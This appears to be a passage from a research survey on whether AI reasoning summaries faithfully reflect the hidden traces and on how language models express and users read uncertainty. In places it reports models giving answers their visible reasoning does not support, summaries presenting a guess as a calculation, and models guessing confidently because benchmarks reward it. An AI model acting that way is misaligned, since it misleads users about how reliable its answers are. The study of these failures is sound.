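*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines 697 reasoning traces that accompanied wrong answers to counting tasks. In 434 of them, a reader could not have derived the answer from the visible reasoning. Some traces contained no arithmetic, some contradicted the answer, and in others the model endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting began. However, the paper cautions that some providers show a paraphrase of a hidden trace, and in those cases the model may have written out arithmetic that the paraphrase omitted.

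Real summaries sometimes reveal a guess. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports nine summaries of Claude Opus traces that gave the answer before deriving it, eight of which kept that order. But another summary presented a tentative recollection as a definite value, and one omitted all the mathematics.

### What OpenAI tested

The test results OpenAI has published for its summariser concern safety. OpenAI trained the summariser not to produce content that its policies prohibit, then gave o1-preview a standard set of prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests. In 0.06% of the responses, the summary contained prohibited content but the answer did not. OpenAI also found no summaries that improperly reproduced training data. It relied on these results for the full version of o1 because that version launched with the same summariser.

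For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that the summariser scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means it never produced unsafe content. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.06%, which leaves out cases where the answer was also unsafe. OpenAI doesn't describe the later score as having that exclusion.

OpenAI's accounts of these tests include no score for how accurately the summaries reflect the traces. A summariser could get a perfect safety score by writing "Thinking about the question" every time. Safety training can even reduce accuracy, because an accurate summary of a trace with prohibited content may have to include some of that content.

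Auditors could test a summary's accuracy with the two measures they use for citations, recall and precision. Recall would be the share of the trace's important steps that the summary includes, and precision would be the share of the summary's statements that the trace supports. In the dosing example, the trace has three steps: a guess, a check against the four-hour gap and a check against the daily limit. The accurate summary includes all three and adds nothing, so it scores 100% on both. The misleading summary omits the guess, so its recall is 67%. Its two claims about the rules the model used are true, but its third claim, that the model calculated the time, is false, so its precision is also 67%.

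These scores would have the same weakness as citation scores, because they would count every step equally. A summary of a long trace could omit the guess, which the reader most needs to know about, and still score 95%. A better test might be to give people either the trace or the summary and ask them whether the model had calculated its answer or guessed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both the traces and the summaries, so they could run either test on thousands of responses. Anthropic could also use the results to support its statement, in *Extended thinking*, that summaries preserve the key ideas of the trace.

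Outside researchers can do less. They could write their own summaries of DeepSeek's open traces and measure what they leave out, but the results might not apply to the summarisers in commercial products.

### When the summary is empty

Raina and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning summaries were often missing. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. They tried three prompts. One gave little guidance, one set out an expert's step-by-step method, and one had the model work out a method from the Court's official guide.

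| Prompt | Average reasoning tokens billed | Empty summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 1,709 | 50% |
| Expert's method | 2,016 | 20% |
| Method from the Court's guide | 3,550 | 7% |

Raina and colleagues note that OpenAI billed thousands of reasoning tokens for the responses with empty summaries, so the model had not skipped its reasoning. Summaries were less often empty when the traces were longer, but three prompts are too few to show that length was the cause, and the prompt with the Court's guide also used a higher reasoning setting. The results cover one model and 22 cases.

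A software fault may have contributed to the empty summaries. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, one contributor reproduced a fault that made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return nothing when asked for a "concise" summary, though the other settings still worked. If this fault had affected every request in the legal study, all the summaries would have been empty, so it can't easily explain rates as different as 50% and 7%.

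Developers have also reported blank summaries from other models. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one developer reported that GPT-5 returned no summaries by default, and returned them about half the time or more when he requested them. He wanted to show them to his product's users because he thought seeing sources and steps would build trust. These reports are anecdotes, but they are consistent with Google's advice that developers should be prepared for missing summaries.

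When the summary is empty, the reader can see only the reasons given in the answer. In the legal study, three law students rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4's written assessments covered each step of the legal test, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 4.27 when the model's prediction matched the Court's decision and 4.20 when it didn't, so the thoroughness of the visible argument barely indicated whether the prediction was right.

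## How sure a model is and how that is measured

Readers who can't judge an answer by how thorough its argument looks need another sign of when to doubt it. The model's stated confidence could be that sign, but only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

An assistant can be unsure of an answer for quite different reasons:

- Chance in the world. Nobody can say for certain whether two paracetamol tablets will clear a particular headache within an hour, so even an excellent pharmacist could only give odds.
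- An unclear question. "Can I take two more?" doesn't specify two of what.
- Missing knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Statisticians call the last kind epistemic or model uncertainty, and more training data can usually reduce it. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) group randomness and unresolvable ambiguity together as data uncertainty. They warn that methods for separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty are often unreliable.

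A single percentage doesn't show these differences, so someone who reads "60% sure" can't tell whether to rephrase the question, look elsewhere or accept that nobody knows. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) therefore argues that models should give the reason for their doubt, such as "It depends on what you meant" or "I do not recall". Most tests of confidence avoid this problem by using questions with one clear answer, where the main uncertainty is whether the model has learned it.

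### Scoring ten answers

A model is perfectly calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. Researchers usually measure how far a model falls short with the expected calibration error or the Brier score. The table shows an invented example of ten answers and the confidence that two assistants, A and B, attached to them.

| Answers | Right? | A's confidence | B's confidence |
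|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | No | 90% | 60% |
| 6 and 7 | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| 8 to 10 | No | 60% | 60% |

To find the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group answers with similar confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. A was right on four of the five answers it gave at 90% and two of the five at 60%:

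ECE for A = 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

All of B's answers are in one group, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. ECE can depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between groups, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

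Brier score for A = (4 × 0.1² + 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.225

Brier score for B = (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.240

Overstating confidence worsens a model's expected Brier score, for which lower is better. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

B is better calibrated, but A has the better Brier score because its confidence is usually higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Ten answers are far too few to judge a real system, since one that is right 90% of the time could easily get four out of five.

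### Telling right answers from wrong ones

B's confidence is the same for every answer, so it is useless for deciding which ones to accept. Yona, Geva and Matias use almost the same example to explain the difference between calibration and discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A gave the right answer higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. B's is 0.5.

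If A's developers replaced every "90%" with "80%" and every "60%" with "40%", A would be perfectly calibrated on these answers, but its AUROC would still be 0.71. Developers can correct a model's calibration by relabelling its scores, but to improve discrimination they need better information about which answers are wrong.

GPT-4 has behaved much like B. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave it school maths problems and asked it to reason step by step. It got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. The ECE was only 0.064, but the stated confidence didn't help identify the 6.4% of answers that were wrong.

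A's score of 0.71 is typical of current methods. Yona and colleagues found that published results on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. The share of right answers withheld became negligible only at 0.95 or above, which no method they reviewed had reached on questions that require knowledge.

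### Estimating a model's confidence

The estimate that needs the least extra computation uses token probabilities, which a language model already calculates as it writes. But these probabilities depend on the wording as well as the claim. A model might divide its probability between "1,000 mg", "1 g" and "two 500 mg tablets", so that each looks unlikely even though all three mean the same. A false statement can also look likely. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the last. The companies behind the leading commercial models also generally don't release these probabilities.

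Repeated sampling avoids the problem of wording. Researchers ask the same question several times and check how far the answers agree. In semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, software first groups the answers by meaning, then calculates

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose ten runs of a question about the largest single dose give "1,000 mg" three times, "1 g" twice, "two 500 mg tablets" twice and "2,000 mg" three times. Counted as four different answers, they have an entropy of 1.37. Grouped by meaning, they split seven to three, and the entropy is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed.

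According to Yona, Geva and Matias, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. It can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers also have an entropy of 0. It also multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Xiong and colleagues used a simpler version on GPT-3.5, measuring the share of five answers that agreed. On maths problems, this had an AUROC of 0.93, up from 0.55 for the model's stated confidence. On professional law questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.52 to 0.66, perhaps because arithmetic errors vary more from run to run than mistaken beliefs about the law.

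Verbalised confidence needs only one answer and works with any model, which makes it the easiest kind to show users. Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly stated numbers between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. People state their confidence in much the same way, so the models may have been imitating them. Newer models did better, with the average ECE falling from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, but the AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.63.

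A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Probes don't rely on the model's choice of words, but they need access to its internals. Yona, Geva and Matias report that probes often work poorly on kinds of question they weren't trained on. They take this as a sign that the information needed to recognise an error is often missing from the model. Other researchers think the information is there and that better probes will find it. The poor results from existing probes are consistent with both views.

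*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The table shows the results for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

| Source of the confidence estimate | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.69 | 0.71 |
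| Token probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Repeated sampling, grouped by meaning | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Stated number | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Hedging words such as "probably", when told to hedge | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Repeated sampling was best on both measures, but whether stated numbers or hedging words did better depended on the model. For GPT-5, numbers had an AUROC of 0.72 and hedging words 0.53. For Claude Sonnet 4, numbers had an AUROC of 0.49 and hedging words 0.82. A product that displayed a percentage would have given users some useful information with GPT-5 and none with Claude Sonnet 4. Refusals were counted as zero confidence, so part of the difference may come from how often each model declined questions it would have got wrong.

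### Words that match the model's own confidence

All these tests compare confidence with whether the answer was right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, propose comparing it with the model's internal confidence instead. They estimate internal confidence by asking the question 20 more times and counting the answers that don't contradict the original one. They also have a language model rate how decisive the original wording was, from 0 to 1. For an answer with one claim,

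faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model writes "An adult can definitely take 2,000 mg at once", with a decisiveness of 1, but eight of the 20 further answers contradict it. Its internal confidence and its faithfulness score are both 0.6. If the model had written "I think it's 2,000 mg, but I'm not sure", with a decisiveness of 0.6, it would have scored 1, even though the dose is wrong in both cases. A model that gave the same wrong dose in all 20 further answers could write "definitely" and still score 1.

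A model that is nearly always internally confident could do well on this measure by always sounding certain. To prevent this, the researchers gave equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. Without special instructions, the GPT and Gemini models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged. Telling them to hedge when uncertain helped a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and things, but it scored 0.59 on ordinary search questions.

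Tao and colleagues are more optimistic about such instructions because they found that these made models' hedges much more informative. This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 study by Yona and colleagues. That study compared hedges with the model's consistency, while Tao and colleagues compared them with accuracy and tested newer models. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found extreme variation. At best, emphatic phrases matched right answers and hedges matched wrong ones perfectly, and at worst the relationship was reversed.

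More elaborate prompts may help. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes one with an instruction to reflect on confidence before each claim, and another that allows fillers such as "uh" and "I guess" only when they match the model's confidence. Developers can also train a model to hedge. Tao and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate its uncertainty on 200 questions, then trained it on answers whose wording matched those estimates. The AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on a different set of questions, but reached only 0.58 on the remaining questions from the original set.

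A model could also learn to hedge in the right places for reasons unrelated to its confidence in the particular answer. The 2026 paper by Yona, Geva and Matias gives the example of a model that hedges whenever a question contains a rare name, which would often look faithful. The paper also points out that training examples go out of date. If developers train a model to write "I don't know" about a fact it has since learned, they teach it to express doubt it doesn't have.

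Faithful expression is appealing mainly because it seems achievable. A model only has to report how likely it is to give the same answer again, not detect every error. Yona, Geva and Matias also propose reserving the term "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently, so that a hedged error would count as a hypothesis. This gives developers a clearer target, but the model's consistency matters to someone deciding whether to take four tablets only if consistent answers are more likely to be right.

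### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, begin in the initial training on text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from other people's. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after this stage should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. It could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but this stage trains it to imitate its training text, and that answer would be a poor imitation.

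Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, even guessing a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who want to top the leaderboards therefore have a reason to produce models that guess.

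Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target to existing benchmarks. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0 and a wrong answer would lose 9. If the model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so it should decline. If it has a 95% chance, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, so it should answer. In general, the penalty for a target of *t* is *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above the target.

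Kalai and colleagues support their case with mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, but don't test whether changing how benchmarks are scored would change models. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports some evidence that incentives matter. Its training method rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors. Afterwards, most of the model's errors came with low confidence, and its accuracy did not fall. The paper concludes that the model already contained a signal of its uncertainty and that training helped it put that signal into words.

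A serious objection is that better incentives can't help a model recognise errors it has no means of detecting. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that this is the main problem, and that penalising wrong answers will mostly make models withhold more right ones. They cite work in which models trained to confess their misbehaviour learned to admit deliberate safety violations but not hallucinations. The two accounts are partly compatible, since scoring can explain why a model answers despite being unsure, while its weak ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones explains why it withholds so many right answers when it declines more often.

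The incentive also comes from the people who rate answers during training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that they often prefer confident answers. This preference may explain overconfident wording better than benchmark scoring does, because a grader who checks only the final answer would give "probably 1,000 mg" and "definitely 1,000 mg" the same mark. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards, but the chart doesn't show which reward caused the change.

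Some theorists consider hallucination unavoidable whatever the incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions, do simple sums and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate but would be of little use as a general assistant.

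Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. Under their proposed scoring, a model that gave the daily paracetamol limit as 3,900 mg would lose as many points as one that gave it as 40,000 mg.

### Results for 2026 models

The best current models state their confidence much more usefully than GPT-4 did, though others still do this poorly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

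| Model or person | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% confidence | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newest Google models in the test. Nearly all its stated probabilities were around 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the book questions.

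The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates. A model that got 90% of the questions right and always claimed to be certain would score 0.10, slightly better than either leader. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its actual score of 0.103 shows that it tended to be more confident when it was right. This may come partly from recognising the type of question. A question about a Madrid kiosk is obviously unanswerable, while a question about a drug dose gives no such clue that the model will get it wrong. The comparison with people also rests on a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

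Longer reasoning seems to help up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from low to standard reasoning effort, but did not improve further at high effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as better calibration, though more accurate answers could also explain it. Tao and colleagues found that, compared with no reasoning, about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question improved how GPT-5 expressed its confidence, both in numbers and in hedging words.

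Yona, Geva and Matias cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better but hallucinated more and were worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. They argue that this happens because current training rewards a model for completing its reasoning and giving an answer, even when it should stop and decline.

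## How people read an assistant's expressions of doubt

Most assistants don't show users how confident the model is, so users have to judge it from the wording of the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this.

### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

The researchers showed 122 people in the United States a series of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities but didn't show it to the participants. Because the researchers chose questions from across the range of confidence, the models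 got only 50% to 63% of them right.

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

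The models therefore had information about their likely errors that their explanations didn't convey. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons but didn't test them. Training on people's ratings may favour detailed, convincing explanations. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, it may simply continue with text that fits it.

### Longer explanations and added hedges

In a second experiment, another 179 people saw responses in nine styles. Each style combined a level of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence, so "I am sure" could appear with an answer to which the model had given a low probability.

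Participants still gave "not sure" answers the lowest chance of being right and "sure" answers the highest, for all three models. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. By the same pattern, adding a paragraph about how the liver processes paracetamol would make an answer about the dose more convincing, whether or not the dose was safe.

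Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reanalysed the second experiment, keeping only the judgements where the two happened to match. If a model had low confidence in an answer, for example, they kept only the estimates of participants who had read "I am not sure".

In these matched cases, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right from wrong answers than estimates based on the ordinary explanations. The second improvement was clear for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but less certain for PaLM 2. The researchers tuned the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence, though they report that the results don't depend much on them. A bigger limitation is that no participant used an assistant whose hedges were consistently informative. Users of such an assistant might learn to rely on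 its hedges more than these participants did, or might stop noticing them.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to improve on it. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

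Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reported a similar result in 2020, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in an AI model, but that alone wasn't enough to improve their decisions.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Doubt may be more useful when people can look for a better answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Three groups also had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, while a fourth had no AI. One group saw first-person doubt in half the engine's answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Another saw impersonal doubt in half the answers, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...". The third saw answers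 without any hedges.

Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the engine's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but they were weaker and not statistically significant. This alone doesn't show that the first-person wording works better, because the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

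Kim and colleagues had worried that hedging might make the engine seem more human or more open, and so more trustworthy. The lower agreement suggests that any such effect was too small to outweigh the doubt.

The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers had attached hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so participants couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. Their exploratory analysis suggests that participants did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. One plausible explanation is that hedges prompted people to check, and checking is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one.

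The result might not carry over to a more accurate assistant. Suppose hedges make users reject ten more answers in every hundred, whether the answers are right or wrong. If the assistant is right half the time, users reject five more wrong answers and five more right ones. If it is right 90% of the time, they reject one more wrong answer and nine more right ones. An accurate assistant's hedges therefore need to appear mainly on its wrong answers, or lead people to a check that settles whether the answer is right.

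### Probability words

Even a model that hedges on the answers it should may choose words that people misread. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how people understand such words with how models use them. They used psychology studies to compile a table of 115 phrases and the probability each one conveys to people, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They also asked models questions, told them to express uncertainty in words, and gave each phrase the number that best helped predict which answers were right.

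The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions.

| Phrase | People's average | Number fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely certain" | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| "Almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "Very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "Likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The numbers in the last column run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers stretched them to fill the scale. They are not the share of answers that were right, so the 0.000 for "likely" doesn't mean that every such answer was wrong. The order of the phrases is more informative than the size of the gaps between them. People take "very likely" as a stronger endorsement than "I think", but for GPT-4o on these questions "I think" was the better sign of a right answer.

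Duan and colleagues also used the human table to turn the models' words into probabilities, as if a reader had taken those words at face value. The AUROC was above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, at 0.41, where a reader would have done better by trusting the less confident answers. With probabilities fitted to the model instead, the AUROC rose to about 0.6.

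Developers could use fitted numbers like these to replace a model's phrase with one that people would read correctly. They would probably need a different set of numbers for each model and perhaps for each subject. Numbers fitted to one model worked reasonably well on others, though unevenly, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on the science questions.

### Marks on words, on steps or on the whole answer

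An assistant can also mark particular parts of an answer as uncertain. If an answer has the right daily limit for paracetamol but its conclusion about single doses is a guess, marking just that conclusion seems more helpful than giving the whole answer one score. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether marking specific parts helps. The 192 participants, nearly all with degrees, saw eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could open the links in each answer or search the web.

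One group saw no uncertainty marks, and three others saw different kinds:

- Token marks shaded individual words red, with darker shades for words to which the model had given a lower probability.
- Relation marks appeared in a diagram of the argument, with a percentage for the main claim and for each point supporting or opposing it.
- Output marks consisted of one bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer.

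| Marks | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Token | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Relation | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Output | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

None of the marks made participants more accurate, and the small differences in the last column could be due to chance. Token marks raised agreement with the AI by about the same amount whether it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) or wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Half the AI's answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. With a more accurate assistant, the same increase in agreement would have raised participants' accuracy without making them better at noticing errors.

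It seems odd that marking words as uncertain would make people agree more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassure readers about particular parts of the text, perhaps because unshaded words look safe. Trusting unshaded words would be a mistake, since token probabilities reflect wording as well as truth, and a false claim could be left unshaded. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

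Relation marks had a different effect. Participants who saw them clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying more on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues think participants used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. They searched more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so the marks may have helped them decide when to search, even though they searched less overall.

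The size of the drop in clicking is uncertain. The paper's figures for the relation group are 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average to the overall figure of 31.8%.

The experiment's three displays differed in more than how finely they divided the answer. The token marks came from word probabilities, while the other two displays used numbers the model stated. The relation diagram also set out arguments for and against the answer, which might have satisfied people even without any percentages. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method and display in practice. That makes the comparison realistic, but the comparison can't show that finer detail itself caused the differences.

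### Fewer marks, with reasons

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented a tool that picks out specific claims in a long answer, ranks them by how urgently they need checking, explains how each might be wrong and suggests a way to check it. One explanation was that the model might have confused a location. They compared the tool with a simpler display that labelled sentences as having low, medium or high support.

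Eighteen participants, mostly students, reviewed one long text with each display and had to make five checks per text. They took 22.3 minutes with U-Lens and 28.8 with the simpler display, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on claims that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the simpler display. They also rated the work less mentally demanding with U-Lens, at 3.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

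Participants judged 72.5% of the checked claims correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study of 18 people could easily miss a real improvement of ten points.

U-Lens gives more detail about each doubtful claim but draws attention to fewer places. One participant said it had reduced a long text to 12 points. This suggests that choosing what to mark and explaining why matters more than marking everything precisely. But the experiment can't separate the benefits of the ranking, the explanations and the suggested checks, because U-Lens added all three at once.

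The savings also depend on U-Lens marking the right claims. The count of wasted checks doesn't include errors that nobody checked because the tool hadn't marked them. One participant said that if there were an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

### A number, a word or no answer

In the largest of these experiments, the form of the signal made little difference. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The chatbot gave a right or wrong answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had no signal. Others had a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording.

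Participants who saw a high-confidence signal rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a low-confidence signal rated it at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers. Confidence labels led to slightly more trust than percentages (by 0.13 standard deviations), but this doesn't make labels better, because many of the answers didn't deserve trust.

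Steyvers and colleagues found much stronger effects from wording. Their participants read 40 answers that expressed varying degrees of confidence, so they could compare "sure" with "not sure". Warren and colleagues showed each person only one answer, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened the effect. Someone who sees "85%" once has nothing to compare it with, but a regular user of an assistant would see many such numbers.

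Regular users would also find out when a confident answer was wrong. After rating the answer, participants learned whether it was right. Trust then fell by an average of 0.57 points on the five-point scale among those who had seen high confidence, and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence.

Numbers let people set their own standards for relying on an answer. An 85% chance of being right may be good enough for watering a plant but not for taking a drug. Developers can also test whether the numbers are calibrated. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which numerical confidence improved people's performance, so the disappointing results above don't rule numbers out.

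People disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, most of whom preferred percentages because they seemed exact. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. In an answer with 20 statements, "85% accurate" would mean that three were wrong, which is different from an 85% chance that the whole answer is right. Assistants could add a short note beside the number to show which meaning applies.

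Words are easier to attach to the claim in doubt, and Kim and colleagues note that people often find them more intuitive than numbers, which even experts misread. But people disagree about what a phrase such as "very confident" means, and Duan and colleagues' results show that a model can use such phrases differently from all of them. An assistant could combine words and numbers by writing "probably (about a 70% chance)". The number would make the word less ambiguous, but the assistant would still need a good estimate of the chance.

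When an assistant declines to answer, the user has no doubtful answer to misjudge. None of these experiments tested declining. Its main drawback, as the previous section explained, is that the model withholds right answers along with wrong ones.

The results from Steyvers and colleagues can support either giving or withholding doubtful answers. Their participants usually accepted the model's answer, and hedges that matched its confidence didn't make their own answers more accurate, which is a reason to withhold answers that are probably wrong. But when participants rejected the model's answer, they did worse than the model, even though it was right only 39% of the time on those questions. In an exam where a blank earns nothing, a doubtful answer is better than none. But someone deciding whether to take four paracetamol tablets at once can wait and ask a pharmacist, so an answer with a 39%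 chance of being right is worse than no answer.

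## Whether sources and explanations help people spot errors

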